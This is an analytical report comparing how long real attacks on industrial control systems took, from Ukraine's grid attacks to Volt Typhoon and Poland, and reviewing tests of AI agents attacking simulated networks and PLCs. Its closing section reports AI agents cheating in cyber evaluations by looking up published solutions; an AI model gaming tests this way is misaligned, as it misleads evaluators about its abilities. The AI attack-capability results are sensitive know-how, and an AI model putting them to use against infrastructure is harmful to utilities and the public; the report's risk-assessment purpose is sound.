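Impact came 11 days after the first trace of the attackers, who spent a week of that time learning about their target. They may have done some of this learning earlier, because in one part of the network they went straight to the most important system, and CERT Polska suspects that they already knew where it was. Some of their attempts on the day failed, most likely because their reconnaissance was incomplete, but they knew enough to cause a crude stoppage.

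As at Petro Rabigh, the victim of this 11-day intrusion misread what had happened. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the plant assumed one of their engineers had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska investigated it as a possible attack because it knew about the others, and without them the intrusion might have been recorded as a contractor's error.

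CERT Polska attributes all the attacks of that day to one group. The group prepared between 19 and 28 times as long at the large plant as at the small one. That difference within one campaign is larger than any change over the decade of Ukrainian attacks, so one intrusion a year is a poor basis for a trend.

### Did Sandworm get faster?

Proska and colleagues treat four of the eight campaigns, the attacks of 2015, 2016, April 2022 and October 2022, as a series that shows the development of one attacker's methods. They describe the attacks as the work, or suspected work, of the GRU. Graham and colleagues do not name a group for Lviv. CERT Polska links the equipment used against Poland to a different cluster, which other companies call Berserk Bear or Static Tundra. The series therefore ends in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI agents had no part in it.

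| Attack | First trace to planned or actual impact | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | 6 to 9 months | About 225,000 customers without power for about six hours |
| December 2016 | About 10 months | Part of Kyiv and its region without power for just over an hour |
| April 2022 | At least 50 days | None, because defenders stopped it |
| October 2022 | 102 to 131 days | Outage of unpublished size |

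The times fell clearly only between 2016 and 2022. They rose from 2015 to 2016 and again from April to October 2022. The 318 days at Ukrenergo in 2016 were about 6.4 times as long as the April 2022 attack took, and about 2.4 to 3.1 times as long as the October one.

Reuse explains the April attack best. The group already had working components from 2016, so it had done much of the development before it entered the victim's network. But reuse cannot explain the October attack, in which the group used a capability that Mandiant had not seen before and that the group apparently developed after gaining access.

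Simpler attacks probably account for more of the difference in October. In 2015 and 2016 the attackers combined the outage with several other disruptive actions against the victims' OT. In October 2022 they took only one disruptive action against OT and limited the others to the IT network. Proska and colleagues infer that lighter and more general tools saved the group time and resources, and they link this to the faster pace of operations in wartime. Simpler methods did not always mean less ambitious attacks. Based on published figures, the April attack could have cut off more people than the other three combined.

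Experience is the hardest of the three to measure. By 2022 the group had been attacking Ukrainian electricity companies for at least seven years and had presumably learned something about their equipment and habits. That should have helped it learn the process faster. In 2015 the group had six to nine months to learn three different control systems, or two to three months each if it took them one after another. For the October 2022 attack, it needed about 75 days to learn one system and build an attack for it. On this rough comparison, the group worked hardly any faster in 2022 but finished sooner because it had less to do.

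Some of the fall may also come from how the start dates were set. The first two attacks are dated from phishing campaigns, and the two in 2022 from the earliest surviving trace. Correcting for this difference would lengthen the later times or shorten the earlier ones, and either would make the fall smaller.

Intrusions still plausibly became two or three times faster over six years, and people achieved this with simpler plans and parts they already had. A future speedup of the same size would therefore not by itself be evidence that AI had caused it. The later cases do not continue the trend. Lviv took 280 days, and the Polish plants took between 11 days and ten months. AI played a very small part in Poland. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote one function of a destructive program used against a manufacturing company on the same day as the attack on the plants. That function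 ran more slowly than a simpler method would have, and it had no bearing on the months that came before.

### The stages side by side

The table shows the stages of each case, with the date of first access beside the case's name. "Shared" means the stage is part of a longer period that nobody can divide into stages, and "no date" means there is no date in the public record. Poland has two rows because its two power plants differ so much.

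No case has a date for every stage. Preparation is undated in almost every case, and the acting stage was short wherever investigators could time it. Most of the months passed between entry and the last few weeks, in the stages from movement through IT to building and testing. The longest of these stages appears to have been learning and building in the October 2022 attack, testing in the Triton attack, and movement through IT at the large Polish plant. In Lviv, and at Ukrenergo up to December, the longest period is one for which investigators have no dated activity.

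| Campaign and first access | Preparation | Movement through IT | Crossing into OT | Learning the process | Building and testing | Acting | Longest known period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, no date | Years | No date | No date | Mostly before access | Mostly before access | No agreed date | Preparation |
| Ukraine 2015, March to June 2015 | No date | Shared | Shared | Shared | No date | One afternoon | 6 to 9 months from entry to outage |
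| Ukrenergo, about February 2016 | No date | Up to 10 months | 1 to 17 December | No date | No date | Minutes | 302 days before the first dated step |
| Triton, by May 2017 | No date | Under a month, if entry was in May | By 29 May | No date | 63 days after the accident, and some before | One evening | Testing, 63 days |
| Industroyer2, by 17 February 2022 | Partly reused from 2016 | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | 72 minutes, stopped | 50 days, not divisible |
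| October 2022, by June 2022 | No date | 10 to 39 days | About 10 July | Shared | Shared | One day in OT | Learning and building, about 75 days |
| Lviv, possibly 17 April 2023 | No date | Traces in April, November and December | No date | No date | Tool existed by 30 October | One night | 218 days without a trace |
| Poland, large plant, March to May 2025 | No date | 7 to 10 months, with a pause | Unclear | Shared with movement | Program dated 3 days before | One day, blocked | Movement and pause |
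| Poland, small plant, 18 December 2025 | No date | None | At entry | 7 days | No date | About 5 hours | Learning, 7 days |

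## Were the slow steps hard, or was the attacker waiting?

During the long gap between entry and disruption, the attackers may have been doing difficult work that left few traces, or they may already have had what they needed and been waiting for the right moment. An AI agent can directly shorten only working time, which the attacker spends on necessary tasks, and not waiting time, when the attacker holds access without needing to do more.

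The invented group that attacked a water utility worked for 140 days and waited for 42 before it stopped the pumps on 1 September. If it had done the same work in 14 days under orders to act on 1 September, the pumps would still have stopped that day, after a wait of 168 days. But it could have entered the network in August instead of March, which would have left the utility a few weeks to find it rather than six months. Faster work can therefore shorten time to impact even when somebody else sets the date, provided the attacker starts later.

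Some pauses fit neither definition because the attackers are busy with another victim. The intruders behind the 2015 blackout had entered at least six organisations, so work at one could have delayed work at another. More people or AI agents would shorten such a delay. Investigators who have only a gap in the traces can't tell this kind of pause from a deliberate wait.

### The case that the work is hard

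Control systems have a reputation for being both easy and nearly impossible to attack. Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017), in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, explain the contradiction by separating interference from targeted manipulation. They accept that weak built-in security leaves the equipment open to interference by people with little skill. But an attacker who wants to make the process do a specific thing without being detected first has to collect and understand a lot of information about that installation. They worked through two examples in a laboratory testbed to show what kinds of information are needed. They doubt that an attacker with few resources and only public tools could carry out such an attack.

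The paper's examples show that process comprehension is a separate task that requires its own expertise. They don't show that it takes months, because the paper covers what an attacker must know and not how quickly anyone could learn it. The doubt about poorly resourced attackers also dates from 2017, when an attacker without an engineer's knowledge had to find an engineer.

Testing is the other reason to expect slow work. An attacker can study a plant carefully and still be wrong about it, and a mistake may stay hidden until the attack runs on real equipment. The 2016 attack on Ukrenergo probably failed in this way. Its malware could in theory have damaged substation equipment, but *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) reports that a basic error made some of its messages meaningless to the devices that received them. A Ukrainian security expert told Maschmeyer that the attackers were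 "just people" who had "screwed it up". A proper trial on matching equipment would very likely have exposed the error, so the attackers probably tested too little, even with most of a year inside the network. The Triton attackers tested on the refinery itself and accidentally shut it down.

Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, offers a more general reason why such operations are slow. He classes them as subversion, meaning that the attacker secretly exploits weaknesses in a system and then uses that system to harm its owner. He describes three qualities that an attacker would want:

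- Speed is the time from starting the operation to producing an effect.
- Intensity is how severe the effect is for each victim and how many victims there are.
- Control is the attacker's hold over the target system and over what happens when it misbehaves.

He argues that improving speed, intensity or control tends to weaken the other two, and calls this the subversive trilemma. An attacker who hurries has less time to study the target, so mistakes and discovery become more likely. A larger effect requires access to more systems or more sensitive ones, which also raises the risk of discovery. Tighter control takes more study and usually a narrower target. An attacker can maximise at most two of the three. Stuxnet had intensity and control, and it took five years to develop.

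He tested the idea on five Russian-attributed operations against Ukraine, where he expected the trade-offs to be mildest. The attackers were skilled, knew the language and often knew the equipment, and most of the operations came from one group that had years to improve.

| Operation | Time from start of development | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Central Elections Commission, 2014 | 3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours, vote unaffected |
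| Three electricity distributors, 2015 | 19 months | Power cut of six hours |
| Ukrenergo, 2016 | 31 months | Power cut of 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, destructive software, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine, and victims in 65 countries |
| BadRabbit, a more controlled successor, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets, most of them in Russia |

The operations against office IT fit the theory fairly well. The attackers who targeted the election commission moved quickly and overlooked its backups. NotPetya's makers worked fast and caused enormous disruption, but lost control of the software, which also spread to Russian companies. They took twice as long with BadRabbit, kept it contained and achieved very little.

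The two attacks on the power grid, the only ones in OT, support it less well. The 31 months for Ukrenergo and the 19 months for the first blackout both appear to start from the same phishing email in May 2014, so the 31 months include the whole earlier operation. Maschmeyer himself says the second attack took another 12 months. Counted that way, the more ambitious attack took less time than the simpler one, presumably because the group had already learned a lot about electricity networks.

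His account of the first blackout has a similar problem. He divides the 19 months into five in which the attackers reached the control systems and 14 in which they learned to operate them. He bases the dividing point on a security company's public report in October 2014 that the group was targeting energy companies, not on traces left at the three distributors, where E-ISAC and SANS date the first access to 2015. The 14 months are therefore an upper limit on the learning, and would include any time the group spent idle or on other victims.

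The attackers may have chosen their timing in that case too. In November 2015 saboteurs destroyed the power lines that supplied Crimea, which Russia had seized the year before, and some analysts thought the December blackout was retaliation. Maschmeyer calls this plausible but finds no conclusive evidence. If the analysts were right, the attackers were nearly ready by November and timed the blackout in response to the sabotage. Delay was also risky. Maschmeyer reports that all the affected companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier but none acted on it, so the attackers owed their extra time mainly to luck.

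Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that Maschmeyer left out several key factors in concluding that cyber operations have limited usefulness. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that any operation relying on secret exploitation faces the trilemma's trade-offs, and so tends to work less well the more urgent the goal. They were debating how much such operations help a state. But if Maschmeyer is right about urgency, the difficulty of the work would itself be a cause of long waits, because it gives a government that might want to disrupt a rival's infrastructure in a crisis a good reason to do the slow steps years ahead.

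### The case that the time is chosen

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, provides the best evidence of attackers who hold access without using it. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory by the US cybersecurity agency, the NSA and the FBI, reports signs that the group had kept footholds in some victims' IT networks for at least five years. The three agencies judge with high confidence that the group wants to be able to reach and disrupt OT in a major crisis or conflict. They base this on its choice of targets and its behaviour, which don't fit ordinary espionage.

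Once the group has working accounts, it shows "minimal activity" apart from exploring the network. It returns to the same organisations over several years to check that its access still works. In one network it probably stole new login data three times in four years. The group seems to be maintaining its access and in no hurry.

Not all of this time was strictly waiting. The agencies found Volt Typhoon mainly in IT networks and describe only one confirmed case in which it had moved into a control system, from which it could have reached a second. At most victims, the group would still have had to cross into OT, learn the industrial process and prepare an attack on it. Its long stays show that attackers can leave an intrusion unfinished for years.

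The group is still active. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), a record for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, dates the campaign from mid-2021 to the present, although the five years CISA reported go back at least to early 2019. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that researchers at the telecoms company Lumen have notified hundreds of victims, including water and energy organisations. The group hides its traffic behind hijacked devices that it replaces every day, and it can assemble a new chain of them in under two minutes. Keeping access therefore takes steady effort. Automation that reduced this effort could let attackers keep access to more victims for longer, in which case AI would lengthen some intrusions.

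The clearest case is Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a small public utility in Massachusetts. SC Media's *US electric utility subjected to almost year-long Volt Typhoon compromise* reports that the intruders had access for over 300 days, starting in February 2023. SecurityWeek reports that they were discovered just before Thanksgiving. That is 267 to 294 days after a February entry, so the 300 days probably include the time it took to remove them. Either way, the figure measures how long detection took, not time to impact, because the intruders disrupted nothing.

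The attackers did more than wait, though. Dragos' *Hunting Active Threats in Littleton's Grid* says they were there to collect data on OT systems, and that Dragos staff found them active close to the utility's OT. MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a notice about that outlet's article, credits the separation between the office and plant networks with keeping them out of OT itself. Nobody has published how the activity was spread over the ten months, so the attackers' working time could have been anything from a few days to most of the stay.

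Dragos thinks that attackers have since begun to do more of the work in advance. *Launched*, Dragos' summary of its 2026 annual report, describes groups that now map control loops, working out which sensors, controllers and actuators belong together and how a process responds to them. One is VOLTZITE, which overlaps with Volt Typhoon and which Dragos moved up to Stage 2. Another, AZURITE, took alarm data and configuration files that Dragos considers useful only for disruption. A third, KAMACITE, surveyed industrial devices in the United States from March to July 2025, apparently covering every part of a control loop.

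Dragos' full report, as quoted in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, goes further than the evidence when it calls this "the removal of the last practical barrier" between access and physical consequences and says the teams "are being told to prepare to act". According to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*, Dragos found no sign that KAMACITE had broken into any of the devices it surveyed. A group that has stolen configuration files still has to understand them, and then test what it builds. Dragos also inferred the orders from the teams' behaviour, and it sells OT monitoring. Still, several groups are collecting such data, which suggests that some attackers now learn the process long before they mean to act.

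When attackers wait after gaining the access they need, time to impact depends mostly on when they decide to attack. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* says that disruption becomes "a question of timing rather than capability" once attackers have had access for long enough. Governments have reason to hold back because the target could respond in kind, but they also have reason to act when a conflict begins. Dragos reports that PYROXENE, a group known for campaigns lasting several years, used destructive software against Israeli targets during the regional conflict of June 2025. Dragos interprets this as the rapid use of access gained earlier. The October 2022 outage in Ukraine also coincided with missile strikes.

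A war could set off a burst of attacks using access that intruders gained years earlier, without anyone having worked faster. The recorded times to impact would be very long, because they are measured from the first intrusion. The time between the decision to attack and the effect would be a better measure of capability, but investigators can rarely date the order to attack because it leaves no trace in the victim's network.

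### What the fast cases can settle

If the slow steps are slow because they are hard, attackers who can skip them should finish quickly. The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline, for example, did not need to know anything about pipelines. They entered the company's office network through an old account that nobody had closed. In the eight days before the ransom note appeared, they gained higher privileges, copied 100 gigabytes of data and deployed their ransomware.

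According to Idaho National Laboratory, a control-room employee saw the ransom note at about five in the morning on 7 May and told a supervisor, who decided to halt operations to keep the attack away from the OT network. By 6:10, about 70 minutes later, the company's staff had shut down the entire 5,500-mile pipeline. They brought the automated systems back on 12 May. The staff, rather than the attacker, produced the physical effect, which is the part of the work that requires process comprehension.

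The Kansas case was faster still. The former employee stopped the treatment process using his phone and a shared password that the utility had not changed since he left. He also turned off a filter, according to Idaho National Laboratory. A utility employee said that customers' drinking water was unaffected. Stopping a process from its own control screen takes little knowledge, though he also knew the plant from working there. An outsider with the same login might have needed longer, but probably not months.

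Both cases fit the view that the work is hard, but they also fit the view that attackers wait by choice, because neither intruder had a political reason to wait. A criminal who delays risks losing access before making any money from it, and the Kansas intruder acted on the spot.

Attacks by skilled saboteurs who had little reason to delay make a better test, and those on Ukraine in 2022 come closest. Before the October outage, Sandworm apparently waited only about 17 days, so it probably spent at least five sixths of its time working. In the April attack, the same group took seven weeks using parts it had already built. An experienced team in wartime therefore needed between two and four months for a tailored attack on a power grid. The ten months at Ukrenergo may have included more waiting, but the group was less experienced then and was building a new kind of malware, so the comparison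 doesn't show how much.

The attack on the small Polish power plant supports the same conclusion for a cruder effect. After their week of study, the attackers apparently waited only four days, until the date of the wider attack.

### Three types of campaign

These cases differ mainly in the effect the attacker wanted, which largely determines how much the attacker has to learn, build and wait for. Most fall into three types.

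In a campaign of planned physical damage, the attacker chooses a physical effect at a particular site and then prepares to cause it. The effect may be wrecked machinery, a blackout or a stopped plant. The attacker has to learn how the site's industrial process works, and a failed attempt may reveal the whole operation.

Ransomware campaigns aim only for payment. Production stops because operators lose the systems they use to see and manage the process, or because the company shuts down as a precaution. The SANS Institute notes that in many of the most disruptive OT incidents of 2025, attackers never manipulated controllers directly.

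Opportunistic tampering with exposed devices means using a device or login that anyone can reach from the internet to change whatever it controls. The attacker often picks the victim because it is reachable and accepts whatever effect follows.

| Type | Knowledge of the process | Usual time to impact | What sets the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned physical damage | Detailed for a chosen effect, less for a crude stoppage | Weeks to more than a year | Readiness, then often a political or military decision |
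| Ransomware | Almost none | Days to weeks | When the criminals are ready to demand payment |
| Opportunistic tampering | Little | Minutes to hours | When the attacker finds a way in |

Ransomware is by far the most common type of attack. Dragos counted 3,300 industrial organisations affected by it in 2025, while the security company Waterfall, cited by TechTarget, counted only 57 cyberattacks with physical consequences worldwide that year. The companies define their cases differently, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Forrester analyst Paddy Harrington told TechTarget that organised criminals have little interest in causing physical harm because hurting people is bad for business.

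Some cases are hard to classify. The small Polish plant counts as planned physical damage because the attackers studied it before they acted, even though the result was crude. Volt Typhoon's intrusions are of the same type but have stopped before the final stage. The Kansas case counts as tampering because an open login was enough, although the intruder deliberately chose his former employer. Groups can also change type. Dragos saw BAUXITE move from hacktivist defacements to destructive software during a regional conflict.

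## What have AI agents managed in tests that resemble these steps?

Saboteurs who want a particular physical effect spend much of their time moving through the office network, learning the industrial process and building the attack. Researchers have given AI agents simplified versions of all three tasks. The best agents can now take over a small, undefended office network from start to finish, and one has completed a short simulated attack on a control system. There have been fewer tests on real industrial controllers, and their results are more mixed. Very few tests include anyone trying to stop the attacker.

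### Two simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which people can safely test attack or defence. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates AI models, has published results for two cyber ranges. Experts built them from computers, services and deliberate weaknesses, with a complete attack route through each. The agent starts with access to the network, so the ranges don't test preparation or first access.

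The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company's office network. Its 32 steps run from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and cover about 20 computers in four sections of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack that begins in the IT network and targets an industrial control system.

How far an agent gets depends on how much computing it may use, which evaluators measure in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on both ranges, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. In its tests, each increase in the token budget by the same factor improved results by a similar amount, with no sign of levelling off. AISI now normally allows 100 million tokens per attempt.

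| Published | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts | Stuck in the IT steps |
| End of April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Stuck in the IT steps |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No new result |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | No result |

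Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It got stuck in the IT part of Cooling Tower, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness in OT. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got stuck in the same part. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5's first score on The Last Ones as 2 of 10.

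Within weeks, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved both ranges. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that this improvement came without a new model release. Once the model could get through the IT steps, it could sometimes finish the control-system part too. AISI's posts up to late October report no newer result for Cooling Tower.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate, since a score of 3 out of 10 is consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. Failed attempts also have no consequences in a test range, so an agent that succeeds three times in ten would need three or four tries on average. In a real network, the first failure might alert the victim and end the campaign.

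The ability to finish The Last Ones spread quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that four released closed models had finished it, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that anyone can download and run, averaged 17 steps but finished once, about three months after Mythos Preview first did.

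Open-weight models matter because their developers can't monitor their use or withdraw them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which predates Kimi K3's test, found that the two leading open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. A full 100-million-token attempt on a range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even the $85 attempt probably cost less than an expert would charge for one of the 20 hours.

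Tests on larger sets of ranges have found the same models less dependable. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) found that leading systems completed a fair share of realistic attack tasks but were not yet reliable from end to end. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested agents on 1,148 automatically built ranges. The agents were much better at breaking into the first machines than at using them to reach more distant parts of the network, which an attacker must do to cross from the office network to the plant.

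### Models released since the summer

Testers have mostly used other measures for later models, so those models' results can't be compared directly with the Cooling Tower results. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Average success on Irregular's multi-step scenarios rose from 27% with Sol to 59% with Astra. A second set of challenges used real software and hardware without planted weaknesses, which are one of the artificial features of AISI's ranges. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

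OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI says a suitably equipped model at this level can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to use them, without step-by-step human direction. These abilities go well beyond what The Last Ones tests. Anthropic's gains looked steadier over the summer. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes Mythos 5's improvement on cyber benchmarks as modest, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 met or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal tests.

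### How long a task can an agent finish?

A cyber time horizon is the length of security task, in expert human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI calculates it from about 95 narrow tasks in which the model must find and use a weakness in one self-contained system. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. It runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve of success against task length to find the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

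In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. Over a year, the first rate gives nearly threefold growth and the second almost sixfold. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

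By then the test had too few difficult tasks to find the limits of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and it also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit on computing. With so few failures on long tasks, AISI could say that both models' horizons were long, but the upper ends of its estimates were largely guesswork.

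The limit on computing is the other reason to treat these figures as low estimates. AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare models over time, and without the limit the success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in the summer, found that raising the limit to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' horizon from roughly two hours to 14. The longest task in May was 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure probably rests on extrapolation. The trend for models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. If the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months, that would mean a doubling about every three months.

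The number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would take on the same task. An hour of expert work takes an agent millions of tokens, and a week takes billions. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. At the price of the $85 attempts, a billion tokens would cost about $850, which a government or a ransomware group could easily afford.

METR, a non-profit research organisation, measures the same thing for software work. AISI calculated in May that METR's results at 80% success implied a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's own figure of 4.7 months. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported a doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer and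 harder tasks. The 27 hours are for tasks the model completes half the time, so they are not comparable with AISI's 14. The similar doubling rates are more informative, because the two organisations use different tasks.

METR's figures are relevant to building an attack because that stage includes writing and adapting software. Neither measure covers tasks that take weeks because someone has to learn how a plant behaves. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, as in code, and may help less where feedback is missing, late or unclear. An attacker who has stolen a plant's drawings but can't safely test anything on the plant has this feedback problem.

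### Tests on industrial controllers

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent that can already reach a controller over the network can cause a lasting physical effect. The test connected four real commercial controllers (PLCs) from different manufacturers, running their normal programs, to computer simulations of four processes involving heating or tanks of liquid. The simulations responded to the controllers' commands as a plant would. The agent received the controller's address, a description of the process and the harmful condition to cause. It did not know how the controller was set up or which of its values mattered.

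Each run allowed up to 100 actions and one hour. A run succeeded if the harmful condition lasted 30 seconds, which the evaluators judged from independent recordings rather than the agent's claims. Five models each tried all 16 combinations of controller and process three times, for a total of 240 runs.

| How the run ended | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never obtained data from the controller | 98 |
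| It obtained data but changed no value that mattered to the process | 5 |
| It changed such a value but did not achieve the lasting effect | 62 |
| It achieved the lasting effect | 75 |

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192. GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in each of the 16 combinations, but all three attempts succeeded in only nine.

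The agents' success depended heavily on which controllers the plant had installed. They obtained data in 118 of 120 runs on two of the controllers, but in only 24 of 120 on the other two. Three of the five models never obtained any data from the second pair. Zhou and colleagues could not say which feature caused the difference, because each controller differed from the others in several ways.

The process affected the best model's results less than the others'. On the two easier controllers, the four weaker models succeeded in 15 of 24 runs with a single tank and 3 of 24 with four linked tanks. GPT-5.5, the best model, caused the lasting effect in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value. Agents also did better with a fuller view of the process. Among runs that got as far as changing a relevant value, 44.2% achieved the effect with the standard view and 64.0% with the fuller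 one.

GPT-5.5 needed less than an hour for something close to process comprehension, which Green, Krotofil and Abbasi argued is a demanding task of its own. But it started with much of what they say an attacker has to collect, including a description of the process and a suitable harmful condition. The simulated processes were also small, and the researchers reset them after every run. An attacker in a refinery would have to find the relevant controller among many and work out what to aim for, with operators watching. PLCBench is therefore good evidence that agents can learn a simple process by trial and error, but little evidence of how long they would need for a whole plant.

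### Adapting and planning attacks

Building an attack often means changing an existing one to suit the victim's equipment. The group behind the April 2022 attack on Ukraine's grid did this when it reused part of its 2016 malware. Researchers at the security company Forescout asked Claude to adapt a known attack on one PLC to another model from the same manufacturer. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* that the work left the device permanently unusable. Jones (2026) reported the same day, in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, that Claude could help develop attack strategies against PLCs that water utilities use. Both articles probably describe the same research.

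The hours Forescout needed are not comparable with the roughly two months that Sandworm apparently took to build its October 2022 attack. Forescout started from a working attack, did not have to learn how an industrial process worked, and had a spare device to test on. An agent that broke a controller in a working plant could cause an accidental shutdown, as the Triton attackers did, and would probably expose the intrusion. A careful attacker would first buy matching equipment and wait for it to be delivered, which AI would not speed up.

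Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that the security company Frenos tested how well ten models could plan attacks. Frenos gave them information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a stated objective, for a total of 2,520 attempts at complete plans. Three models produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts. Three others, which Frenos also considered among the most advanced, succeeded in between 17.9% and 31.9%. The strongest foreign open-weight model reached 36.2% and the strongest American one 5.2%.

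Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the low scores came from lack of ability or from refusals to help. Its researchers say they used a simple setup and that a better one might have raised the scores. The bigger limitation is that nobody carried out the plans. The 2016 attack on Ukrenergo presumably had a sound plan too, but an error in the malware spoiled part of the attack. The test therefore suggests that agents could save time on planning, but it doesn't show that the resulting attack would work.

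### When somebody defends the network

AISI's ranges have no defenders, and an agent that sets off an alarm there is not penalized. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference defenders make in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. They first ran an attacking agent on undefended networks, then repeated some of the tests with AI agents defending the network during the attack. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in all the comparisons.

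In the simpler tests, the attacker had an hour to collect flags, which are markers planted on the machines. On a network of six machines with no defender, it found all six flags in under 30 minutes. It still found four when one defending agent protected a single important machine, but none when defenders covered every machine or one defender controlled the whole network from the centre. On a network of 30 machines, it found 20 of 30 flags without a defender, between 18 and 21 when a defender protected one machine, and none when the defence covered everything.

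The paper's headline result is that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%, but that range excludes the tests with a defender on one machine, in which the attacker kept at least 60% of the flags.

Two larger exercises, from a company that trains military and government teams, had no time limit. In the first, the attacker took over all 16 machines when it was unopposed but none against a defender. In the second, a simulated company network, the defender slowed the attacker to about a third of its earlier speed and reduced the number of captured machines by 45%. In the same network, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 but made serious mistakes, including locking itself out, and the attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence.

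The defenders had advantages that a utility's staff may lack. They had documentation of the network and administrator passwords for every machine, and in the larger exercises they started 30 minutes before the attacker. They also won some of the tests by making every server unreachable, which counts as a complete defence in a training exercise but could stop production in a plant, as Colonial Pipeline's own precautions did in 2021. A defender who has to keep the plant running has fewer options, so these results probably overstate how well the same agents would protect OT.

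The one-hour limit is also a weakness for this report. An attacker who finds nothing in an hour might find something in a week, though the defenders would also have that week to improve their defences. The tests show that an active defence can stop or slow an agent of early 2026 within hours, but not which side would win over the weeks or months that real intrusions last.

### What else the tests leave out

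No test used a real physical process. The closest were Zhou and colleagues' simplified simulations of a few tanks and a heater. A real plant has pumps that wear out, sensors that drift and undocumented changes that engineers made years ago. Its equipment is often old, and the gap between the easy and difficult controllers in PLCBench suggests that unfamiliar equipment stops many agents at the start.

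The tests hardly represent the consequences of being noticed in an industrial network. Sabin points out that even a failed attempt can disrupt the equipment, which can give the intruder away. An agent that worked by trial and error, as the successful agents in PLCBench did, would run this risk repeatedly. An attacker who told it to be cautious would lose some of the speed.

The agents don't always solve the task in the intended way either. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had to discard 5 of the 19 flags from a team of agents in a practice network because the team had looked up published solutions on the internet. Unnoticed cheating would make the agents look more capable than they are.

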